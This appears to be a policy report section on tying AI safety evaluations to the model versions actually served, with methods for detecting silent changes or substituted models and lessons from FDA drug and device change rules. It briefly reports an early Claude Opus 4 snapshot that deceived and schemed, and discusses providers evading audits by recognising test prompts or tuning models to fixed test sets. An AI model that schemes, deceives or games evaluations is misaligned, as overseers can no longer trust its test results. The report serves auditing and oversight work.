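The companies evidently test their models, and most publish the results, but outsiders have no record linking those results to the running service. Such a record would have to connect the identifier that the API returns, the snapshot that the evaluators tested and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. No company in the study ties its content policy to a version. OpenAI's usage policies, for instance, apply to its whole service.

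### GPT-5 and the version its evaluators tested

OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the best documented models in the study. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not connect the two sets of names. An auditor who calls the API therefore cannot tell which snapshot was tested to produce the published scores.

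Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by a fixed identifier. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but these scores do not describe the version on sale. Customers must also trust Anthropic that the API runs the tested weights with the tested prompts and filters.

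Sometimes the developer itself has reported that the tested and released versions differed. In April 2025 Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta said in the announcement that the score, which was near the top of the ranking, came from an experimental chat version, which people could not download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

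Tests of an early version can also make the released model look worse than it is. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it deceived and schemed so often. Anthropic said that this snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions in system prompts and that later training had largely fixed the problem. Readers would need results from the same tests on the final version to tell how much of Apollo's finding still applied.

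Early access is still worthwhile because a developer can fix what testers find before the public is exposed to it. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, an auditor then needs to know whether the public service is the model it audited, and to learn when that stops being true. If the auditor has only a model name, it can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the service as possibly uncertified. Naming the early snapshot in the report and then repeating the most important tests on the released one would avoid much of this uncertainty.

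### The same model from different hosts

Hosts can also serve different versions of a system under one model name. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A refusal rate measured through OpenAI may therefore be wrong for a hospital that uses Azure. Together AI discloses that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq offers the same weights without disclosing their precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together was the only one of the seven hosts to publish such details for each model.

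Hosts also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and AWS kept it until August 2026. An order to stop using a faulty version would therefore have to reach each host separately.

The problem is much worse among unofficial resellers, which offer cheaper access or serve countries where the developer does not sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang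 and colleagues caution that a failed check suggests, but does not prove, that a different model was substituted. Their results don't extend to official hosts such as Azure, which they excluded.

### Permission to test

A researcher who independently tests a service may breach its terms. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count all six as restrictive. That reads the other five companies' terms strictly, since an academic who publishes refusal rates is not obviously building a competitor. Still, the risk is enough to discourage some testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons.

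A provider can score well on disclosure and still forbid testing. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine, because two of the questions did not apply to it, but it also has the most explicit ban. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers that would require new disclosures. They also recommend legal protection for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods and notify the provider.

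### What OpenAI's configuration codes show

OpenAI attaches a code called system_fingerprint to some API responses to mark the configuration. To test whether outsiders could use it as a stable reference, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names, in batches of 100 requests, from 11 March to 10 May 2026. They used a single American account, a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness. They collected 11,600 codes for each name.

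| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The researchers had kept everything on their own side constant, so the variation came from OpenAI's side. Even the dated snapshot that varied least returned 37 codes. This is good evidence that parts of the configuration can change under the same dated name.

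A large provider runs each model on many machines, and two servers with different chips or software could return different codes while holding the same weights and giving almost the same answers. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the code change. The 223 codes for GPT-4.1 therefore cannot show that the configurations were materially different, and Ristea and Mavroudis advise anyone who tests behaviour to treat this variation as noise.

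Measurements of the model's outputs suggest more stability. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI services for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and detected no changes. They tracked one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025, and it returned 129 codes the following spring. The two studies cover different months, and the monitoring was set to report only large shifts. Still, given the contrast, most new codes probably reflect routine infrastructure changes.

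The codes can help show which version an alias points to. The name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. An investigator who had saved the codes could have checked this later. But OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains them, and its newer Responses interface does not return it.

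### Detecting a change from the outputs

One odd answer is poor evidence that a model has changed, because models generate text partly at random. Testers therefore repeat the same request and compare how often each answer comes up, or the probability the model assigns to it.

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the few likeliest tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months, and compared each day's average values with the next day's:

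S = average over all tokens of | mean before − mean after |

They reported a change when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. With this threshold they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. When the researchers contacted the hosts Lambda and Nebius, both declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 cases therefore remain well-founded suspicions, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

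In laboratory tests on 290 altered copies of small models, the method's score, S, was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking one service hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Its main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

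*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero the model should always give the more likely token, but when the two are this close, tiny variations in the servers' arithmetic decide between them, so repeated requests return both. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one token appears.

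The error rates follow from coin-tossing. If the two tokens are equally likely, the chance that n requests to an unchanged model all return the same one is

2 × (½)ⁿ

A tester using one prompt would raise a false alarm 25% of the time with three requests and about 0.2% of the time with ten. The researchers sent three requests a day for each of up to five prompts, averaged the results, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

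In 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of the 53 services they monitored. One was at Together AI, whose public changelog confirms that it redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that name to V3.1 a few days before the Mistral change, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar. The method can't monitor every service, because the researchers found none of the tied prompts it needs on about a fifth of the 131 services they searched.

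### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

These methods compare a service with its own past behaviour. A regulator who wants to know whether a host is running the advertised model needs to compare the host's answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five simple multiple-choice questions, such as asking the model to pick a number or colour at random. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models tend to pick different answers, which can help tell them apart.

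Suppose a trusted service answers a colour question 1,000 times and a suspect service answers it 50 times:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted service | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Suspect service | 20 | 15 | 15 |

If both ran the same model, the combined totals would lead us to expect about 29.5 blue, 15 green and 5.5 red answers from the suspect. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences over all six cells:

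χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected ≈ 20.6

A value this large would arise by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. Miao and colleagues calculate such a probability, p, for each question and combine the five with a formula that gives the most weight to the smallest:

T = average of tan( π(½ − p) )

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5) and the fifth gives p = 0.0001, the combined value is 0.0005. One revealing question is therefore enough to detect a substituted model, even if a dishonest host recognises some of the other questions and sends them to the real one.

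With 50 answers to each question, or 250 requests in all, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct for each of the four advertised models the researchers examined in detail. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of honest services would fail by chance, so a regulator checking 100 honest hosts should expect around five false accusations and would have to repeat those tests.

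The test also reacts to changes in settings. When the researchers kept the same DeepSeek model but added an instruction, such as one to answer in lower case, the service failed the test at least 99% of the time. Yet some larger changes never caused Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fail. Detecting a new system prompt may be useful to a regulator of deployed systems, but a regulator looking for substituted weights would consider it a false alarm. Neither could tell from a failed test whether the prompt or the weights had changed.

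Honest hosts often differ in settings they do not publish. The company TokenRhythm Technologies tried to allow for this in *API-TAIL* (2026). Its testers run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising each of the host's answers is to that copy:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual temperature setting tends to shift all the answers together, so the testers first adjust for that shift. They then count the answers with z above 3, which are more likely to have come from another model. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services.

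The company also mixed in answers from other models to imitate a host that secretly sends 10% of requests elsewhere. With 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adjusted for the same range of honest settings, never detected it in the settings where the company compared them. But *API-TAIL* also reports that, in one setting that imitated ordinary use, the test never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, and detected it only 7% of the time when the share was 25%. Regulators would often need to detect this kind of substitution. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on Claude or GPT.

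### Recognising a configuration already on file

A regulator might prefer to match an unknown service against configurations it has already tested. Behavioural fingerprinting is intended to make this possible by recording characteristic patterns in a system's outputs. Many fingerprinting methods are meant to help developers find stolen models, so they deliberately ignore changes in prompts or settings. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for regulators that is meant to detect these changes.

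Researchers built 237 configurations from 25 open models by varying the temperature, system prompt and precision, and by including versions modified to remove refusals. They asked the models to write random sequences using only two words, such as "car" and "sun", then converted each sequence into zeros and ones and calculated 57 statistics about it. A program trained on known configurations used these statistics to guess which configuration wrote the sequence. With 32 requests, it was right 77% of the time.

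The program was much worse at recognising configurations that were not on file. The researchers hid about a tenth of the configurations from it during training, and it flagged only 41% of the samples from these as new. Only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 checks, 96 of them involving a new configuration, it would raise about 172 flags, of which about 39 would be correct. Most of the confusion was between configurations that differed in one respect, such as the system prompt. A regulator could use this method to suggest which file to consult, but not to establish that a service was unchanged.

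Richardeau and colleagues compare their fingerprints to number plates, which are useful although criminals can forge them. Their method assumes that the provider is honest. A dishonest provider could recognise a test prompt, especially one as distinctive as the letter "x", and answer it with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest making tests resemble normal traffic by sending them from varied accounts and locations. They also suggest publishing some of the test prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a changing set secret. If only the secret prompts showed a change, the auditor would suspect that the provider had adapted to the test.

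### Proofs from hardware and cryptography

A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor isolated from the rest of the computer. The hardware can produce a signed statement of what software is running there (remote attestation). In Ristea and Mavroudis's version, the provider commits to its weights and serving configuration when it starts the system, and the protected area signs every answer. Any change to the configuration produces a different statement. A customer could compare the statement with one in the safety evaluation to check that the tested version is the one running, without seeing the weights.

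Schnabl and colleagues propose running the evaluation in the same kind of protected area and publishing the signed results in a public registry, where users could check that the model answering them is the one the auditors tested. Running their prototype cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as ordinary processing on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs large models. The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect work on CPUs, and this probably accounts for much of the difference from the GPU.

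NVIDIA's H100 has the protected area on the AI chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it the most relevant current technology for AI governance but concludes that it needs more research before governments can depend on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about commercial services and estimates that companies could meet a requirement for attested answers within two or three years by adapting existing equipment. It also reports that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but do not offer it through the APIs of their main AI services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such offering.

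Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the provider keeps its filters elsewhere, it can change them without changing the signed statement. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists further weaknesses, including dependence on a few chip makers and side-channel attacks, in which an intruder learns secrets from clues such as the timing of memory access.

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a model with a particular hash without revealing the weights. The proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls these proofs prohibitive compared with trusted hardware. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, needed several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses almost three times as many parameters for every token.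 Proofs are therefore too slow to accompany every chatbot reply, though an auditor might request them for a few important answers.

Replicate already uses a simpler tool. It identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link of its kind in their study, and it shows that exact identifiers are practical on a commercial service. But a user who sees a hash in an API still relies on Replicate to run the matching file, so Abraham and Bucknall seem to go too far when they suggest that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the running model is identical.

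| Method | Whom or what outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|
| Version names, changelogs and configuration codes | The provider's records and its honesty |
| A content hash shown by a host | The host, to run the file that matches the hash |
| Monitoring a service's outputs over time | The testers, and the provider not to treat test requests differently |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | The testers and the source of the copy, and the host not to treat test requests differently |
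| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever set up the protected area |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and whoever recorded which model the evaluators tested |

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and output tests for continuous monitoring. The monitoring is cheap enough for regulators to start now, as long as they treat an alarm as a reason to question the provider and not as proof of a violation. Regulators could also require every safety evaluation to give the exact API identifier of each snapshot tested. This needs no new technology, and auditors who later obtain attested answers could compare them with those identifiers.

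## Which changes should need a new review, and how drug and device rules decide

Once a regulator knows a model has changed, it must decide whether the old evaluation still holds. A review trigger is a rule for making that decision. Legislators have mostly written vague triggers. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice judge for themselves whether a change is "material", and California does not define "substantially modified".

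American drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that sells an approved tablet may want to use a cheaper filler, open a second factory or buy a faster mixer. Repeating the clinical trials each time would cost far more than most of these changes are worth. But without any review, the company could gradually turn the tablet into a different medicine under the approved name.

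### Routes for changing an approved drug

Section 314.70 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*) requires a company to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every change to a drug that goes beyond the variations its approved application already allows. When the company must do so depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

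| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before distributing the changed product | A new formulation; a different sterilisation method; a new cell line for a protein drug |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, in categories that the FDA has designated | Notify the FDA, then distribute as soon as it receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label; an extra quality check |
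| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Replacement equipment of the same design; less colouring |

The company chooses the route first, but the FDA can overrule it. During the 30-day wait, the agency can reply that the change needs approval. If the agency rejects a manufacturing change after the changed product is on the market, it can order the company to stop distributing that product. The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before distribution, and must include the date of each minor change and the test data in its annual report.

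The rule also lets a company strengthen a warning at once, whereas most other label changes have to wait for approval. An AI rule could similarly let a provider tighten a filter immediately but make it wait before loosening one. The safer direction is not always obvious, though, since a stricter filter might also refuse to help someone who has taken an overdose.

A company cannot use any of these routes to turn its product into a different drug. A new active ingredient, or an injection in place of a tablet, needs a separate application.

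### Sorting changes to a tablet

"Substantial potential" is hardly clearer than "material change", but the FDA has set numerical thresholds for many common cases. Its *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (SUPAC-IR, 1995) covers ordinary tablets and capsules. The agency drew on an industry workshop and on university research into manufacturing and how drugs pass through the gut wall. Congress wrote the same risk-based approach into law two years later, in 1997, and the agency issued the current regulation in 2004, according to FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026).

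SUPAC-IR sorts changes into levels. Take a 400 mg tablet that contains 200 mg of the drug, 116 mg of lactose, 80 mg of cellulose and 4 mg of magnesium stearate. Lactose and cellulose are fillers, which give the tablet its bulk, and magnesium stearate is a lubricant that stops the powder sticking to the machines. If the company wants more lactose and less cellulose, the level depends on the combined change as a share of the tablet's weight:

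| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactose up and cellulose down | 10 mg each | 20 mg each | 30 mg each |
| Combined change | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Likely effect on the tablet | Undetectable | Possibly significant | Probably significant |
| Stability tests | One batch in long-term storage | The same, plus three months of accelerated ageing for one batch | The same, with accelerated ageing for up to three batches |
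| Dissolution tests | The usual quality test | Tests that depend on the drug's solubility and absorption | A comparison of the old and new tablets over time |
| Study in people | None | None | Yes, unless laboratory tests reliably predict the result |
| Route | Annual report | Approval first | Approval first |

The limits differ by ingredient. Adding 10 mg of lactose can be a Level 1 change, but adding 2 mg of magnesium stearate would be Level 2, because this lubricant repels water and too much of it can slow the tablet's dissolution. The European Commission's one-third rule for modified AI models is much cruder, since it depends only on the amount of training computation, regardless of what the model learned.

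For a Level 2 change to a drug that dissolves and absorbs easily, the company can show that 85% of the drug dissolves in dilute acid within 15 minutes. For many other drugs, it compares how much of the old and new tablets has dissolved at several times, using at least 12 tablets of each. The FDA suggests a similarity factor:

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀( 100 / √(1 + D) )

D is the average squared difference between the two percentages. Suppose that 40%, 65%, 82% and 92% of the old tablet has dissolved after 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, and 34%, 58%, 77% and 90% of the new one. The differences are 6, 7, 5 and 2 points, so D is 28.5 and f₂ is about 63. An f₂ between 50 and 100 suggests that the tablets are similar. A constant difference of 10 points would give an f₂ just under 50.

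The rules are stricter for some drugs because a small difference in dose can be dangerous. For warfarin, which prevents blood clots, any change in inactive ingredients beyond the Level 1 limits counts as Level 3. An AI rule could similarly require a new review for smaller changes to a medical assistant than to a game.

SUPAC-IR also prevents gradual drift by requiring a company to measure each recipe change from the approved composition. The company therefore cannot add 10 mg of lactose every year and call each addition Level 1. The EU's "safe reference model" rule lacks a fixed starting point and might let an AI provider compare each release with the one before.

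Changes to a drug's manufacturing site and process have their own levels. A company that moves production within one building, keeping the same equipment and experienced staff, reports the move in its annual report. Moving production to another city requires a notice, stability data and a dissolution comparison. Mixing the powder for longer than the tested range requires a notice and a dissolution comparison, but replacing wet granulation with direct compression of dry powder requires approval and normally a study in people. The guidance does not settle how to treat several changes made together, and the FDA asks companies to contact it about those. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes, showed why this exception is sensible.

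In March 2026 the FDA asked for comments on revising these guidances, most of which date from 1995 to 1997, because later guidance conflicts with some of their recommendations. The agency still thinks the basic approach is useful because it reduces the number of approvals and leaves reviewers more time for risky changes.

### Whether the changed drug still works the same way

The study in people for a Level 3 change tests whether the old and new tablets are bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the drug into the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. Each volunteer takes one version after an overnight fast and, once the drug has left the body, takes the other. Half take the new tablet first. Researchers draw blood repeatedly and calculate the drug's peak concentration and the area under the concentration curve, which measures total exposure.

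The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old must usually lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A new tablet passes if its peak blood level is 95% of the old one's, with an interval from 88% to 103%. With fewer volunteers, the estimate might still be 95%, but the interval could run from 78% to 116%, and the tablet would fail. The company must show that the tablets are alike, so it gains nothing by running a study too small to find a difference.

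Showing bioequivalence makes it unnecessary to repeat the clinical trials, because blood concentration predicts the effect of most tablets well. If the same chemical reaches the blood in the same way, doctors can expect the original trial results to apply.

Biological drugs, which manufacturers make with living cells, are harder to compare. Their proteins are large, and small differences in folding, attached sugars or clumping can change how the body responds. FDA (2004) notes that its rule, as first proposed, covered licensed biological products as well as ordinary drugs. Manufacturers of these products use comparability testing, in which they measure the protein's structure, purity, biological activity and stability before and after a change, and add studies in animals or people if the results leave doubt. They have to show that the two versions are highly similar, though not necessarily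 identical, and that the remaining differences should not harm patients. This takes more judgement than checking whether an interval lies between 80% and 125%.

### The reformulation of Eprex

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States, largely for patients with kidney failure. Until 1998 it contained albumin from human blood to keep the hormone stable. European regulators feared that blood products could carry the human form of mad cow disease, so the company replaced the albumin with glycine and polysorbate 80, a detergent common in food and medicines, but kept the same active ingredient.

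Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red-cell aplasia, and many needed regular transfusions. Doctors had reported only a few such cases before 1998. In 2002 Nicole Casadevall and colleagues described 13 patients in the New England Journal of Medicine. Two years later, Charles Bennett and colleagues counted the cases reported between January 1998 and April 2004. They found 175 with Eprex, 11 with the rival drug Neorecormon and 5 with Epogen, an American product with the same active ingredient as Eprex.

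Bennett's team also adjusted for how many people had used each product. From 2001 to 2003 there were about 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years with the new Eprex, 6 with the old formulation, 1 with Neorecormon and 0.2 with Epogen. At the highest rate, a one-year trial of 1,000 patients would have had about a one in six chance of seeing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the company would have needed about 16,600 patients.

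To look for the cause, investigators used records of brand, formulation, container and method of injection. Epogen still contained albumin, so they suspected the reformulation of Eprex. But Neorecormon also contained no albumin and rarely caused the disease, so the lack of albumin could not be the whole explanation. Nearly all the patients had received Eprex under the skin, where proteins tend to provoke a stronger immune reaction than they do in a vein.

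Scientists proposed several ways in which the new formulation could have caused the antibodies:

- Polysorbate 80 dissolved chemicals from the uncoated rubber stoppers in ready-filled syringes, and these stimulated the immune system. The company's own researchers favoured this explanation.
- The protein was less stable without albumin and formed clumps when pharmacies or patients stored it too warm.
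- The detergent formed tiny clusters that held several molecules of the hormone, which the immune system could mistake for a virus.

The company switched to coated stoppers, and European regulators told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients. Hospitals also took more care over storage. Bennett and colleagues found that the rate fell by 83% after changes in storage, handling and injection. Because the measures overlapped, the fall does not show which one mattered most. Huub Schellekens and Wim Jiskoot, who study immune reactions to protein drugs, disputed the stopper explanation, and researchers never fully settled the question.

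Prior approval would not have prevented this harm, since the regulators already knew about the reformulation and had wanted it. The dated record of the change was more useful, because investigators could use it to decide where to start looking. An AI evaluation likewise can't be relied on to prevent a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

### Change plans approved in advance

The drug rule also lets a company submit a test protocol for a future type of change. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may later be able to make that change with less review. The agency has taken this idea much further for medical devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US device rules assume a product will stay largely the same after review, but AI developers expect to keep changing theirs.

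The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists specific planned changes and the performance the manufacturer expects. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. The August 2025 edition keeps the same parts.

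Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the plan does not cover the update. Releasing the update anyway could make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new review.

The agency wants plans to contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. It will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. Labels should tell users that the device has a plan and, where relevant, what has changed. Manufacturers bring many US devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version the FDA reviewed, without any updates made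 under the plan, to guard against drift between products.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes how Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a serious lung disease, was updated under its plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The developers used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and compared subgroup results with the previous version's.

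Two versions of a system can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each gets 90 of 100 patients right but they fail on different ones, 20 patients will get a different answer. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss a partial remedy called update compatibility, which limits an update so that the system behaves as before wherever continuity matters. A plan could, for instance, cap the number of patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly and the new one does not.

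Few manufacturers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify the barriers to using the plans. For 72% of the plans, public documents covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

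Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* finds 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 the first paper counts for 2024 alone. Inconsistent records may partly explain the difference, since the FDA's database and the individual device summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 devices. The radiology review also found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Both studies measure use and paperwork, so they do not show whether plans make patients safer.

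### Three triggers for AI services

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation. If another company made the change, the regulator may also have to reconsider who counts as the provider.

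Under a drift trigger, the provider must update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold. For example, the model might follow a required data format less often.

A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes part of the system layer, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool. The provider has to disclose the change in a log within a fixed period.

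Like the drug rule, this arrangement requires a record of every change and a full review of the few that seem dangerous. The component trigger would be the easiest to enforce because it needs no threshold. The other two require a test after each change to find out whether they apply, so regulators would need a cheap screening test that serves the same purpose as the dissolution test for tablets. Abraham and Bucknall give their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

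They also warn that providers may optimise for the test set. If a regulator checks refusals with the same 500 requests every time, a provider can train its model to refuse those 500 while it becomes more willing to answer others. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because engineers who adjust every update until it passes will tend to keep versions that happen to do well on those requests.

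Regulators could change the questions regularly or let qualified outsiders hold a secret set. Abraham and Bucknall think this would reduce the problem but not remove it. New questions also make old scores useless for comparison, unless the provider has kept the old version for evaluators to retest.

### Five changes under three schemes

The drug and device columns below are analogies because neither rule was written for general chatbots. The device column applies to a provider that has an approved plan for routine changes to prompts, filters and serving software.

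| Change to a chatbot | Drug routes | Plan approved in advance | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt line that asks for shorter answers | Annual report | No new submission if the tests pass | Log entry; new documentation if answers drift |
| A stricter safety filter | Notice at the time of the change | No new submission if the tests pass | Log entry; full evaluation if refusals change significantly |
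| Quantized weights | 30 days' notice, with a comparison of the two versions | No new submission if performance stays within set limits | Nothing unless scores or answers pass a threshold |
| A tool that lets the model run code | Approval first | New submission, unless the plan names the tool and its limits | Log entry; full evaluation if a dangerous capability appears |
| New post-training to improve reasoning | Approval first | New submission, because the aim is too open-ended | Full evaluation if capability passes a threshold |

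The first row is a difficult case. Such an edit made Claude Code worse, and Anthropic's tests missed the decline. Prompt edits also caused some of Grok's worst behaviour. "Prompt edit" is therefore too broad a category. The FDA avoids the same problem with inactive ingredients by treating lactose and magnesium stearate differently. A regulator could likewise set a higher level for changes to lines about dangerous requests than for changes to lines about style, but nobody has a table of tolerances for prompt wording.

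A stricter filter gets the fastest treatment under the drug analogy but possibly the slowest under the capability trigger, which applies to any large increase or decrease in refusals. A provider should be able to add a filter to block a newly discovered jailbreak without waiting for a full evaluation, then test for needless refusals afterwards.

The third scheme has a gap because Abraham and Bucknall's list of components covers the software around the model but omits the weights. Read literally, their proposal would require a log entry for a corrected typo in the prompt but not for quantized or retrained weights, as long as test scores stayed within the thresholds. Adding weights to the list would fix this with almost no extra work.

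OpenAI's GPT-4o update belongs in the last row, as new post-training, but it might not have crossed a capability threshold. A drift test could have detected the new tone if its prompts had been broad enough. Under the drug routes, a regulator would have reviewed the update before release, probably using the same test results that had reassured OpenAI.

### No counterpart to bioequivalence

The analogy with drugs is weakest on what to measure. A blood test can stand in for a tablet's effects because the same chemical acts in the same way. A chatbot performs thousands of different tasks, and its performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on another. No single measurement would have revealed both the 2023 change in GPT-4's refusals and the change in how it followed instructions. Comparability testing for biological drugs is a closer match because it relies on many measurements and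 expert judgement, but Eprex shows how much it can miss.

Narrow AI devices are an exception. A change plan suits Fibresolve much better than it would suit ChatGPT, because Fibresolve has one task and doctors already agree that sensitivity and specificity matter for it. A hospital's triage tool could have such a plan even if the general model inside it could not.

AI regulators could still borrow the statistics. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the regulator requires the 90% confidence interval for any fall in that rate after an update to stay below 2 percentage points. With about 640 requests each to the old and new versions, the interval would extend 2 points on either side of the estimate, so even an update that changed nothing would fail about half the time. With 2,500 requests each, it would extend about 1 point, and an update with a measured fall of just under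 1 point would pass. Running those 5,000 requests costs little compared with a study in people. As with tablets, a provider that tested too little would fail instead of benefiting from the uncertainty. The hard part is agreeing on which requests to include and how large a fall is acceptable.

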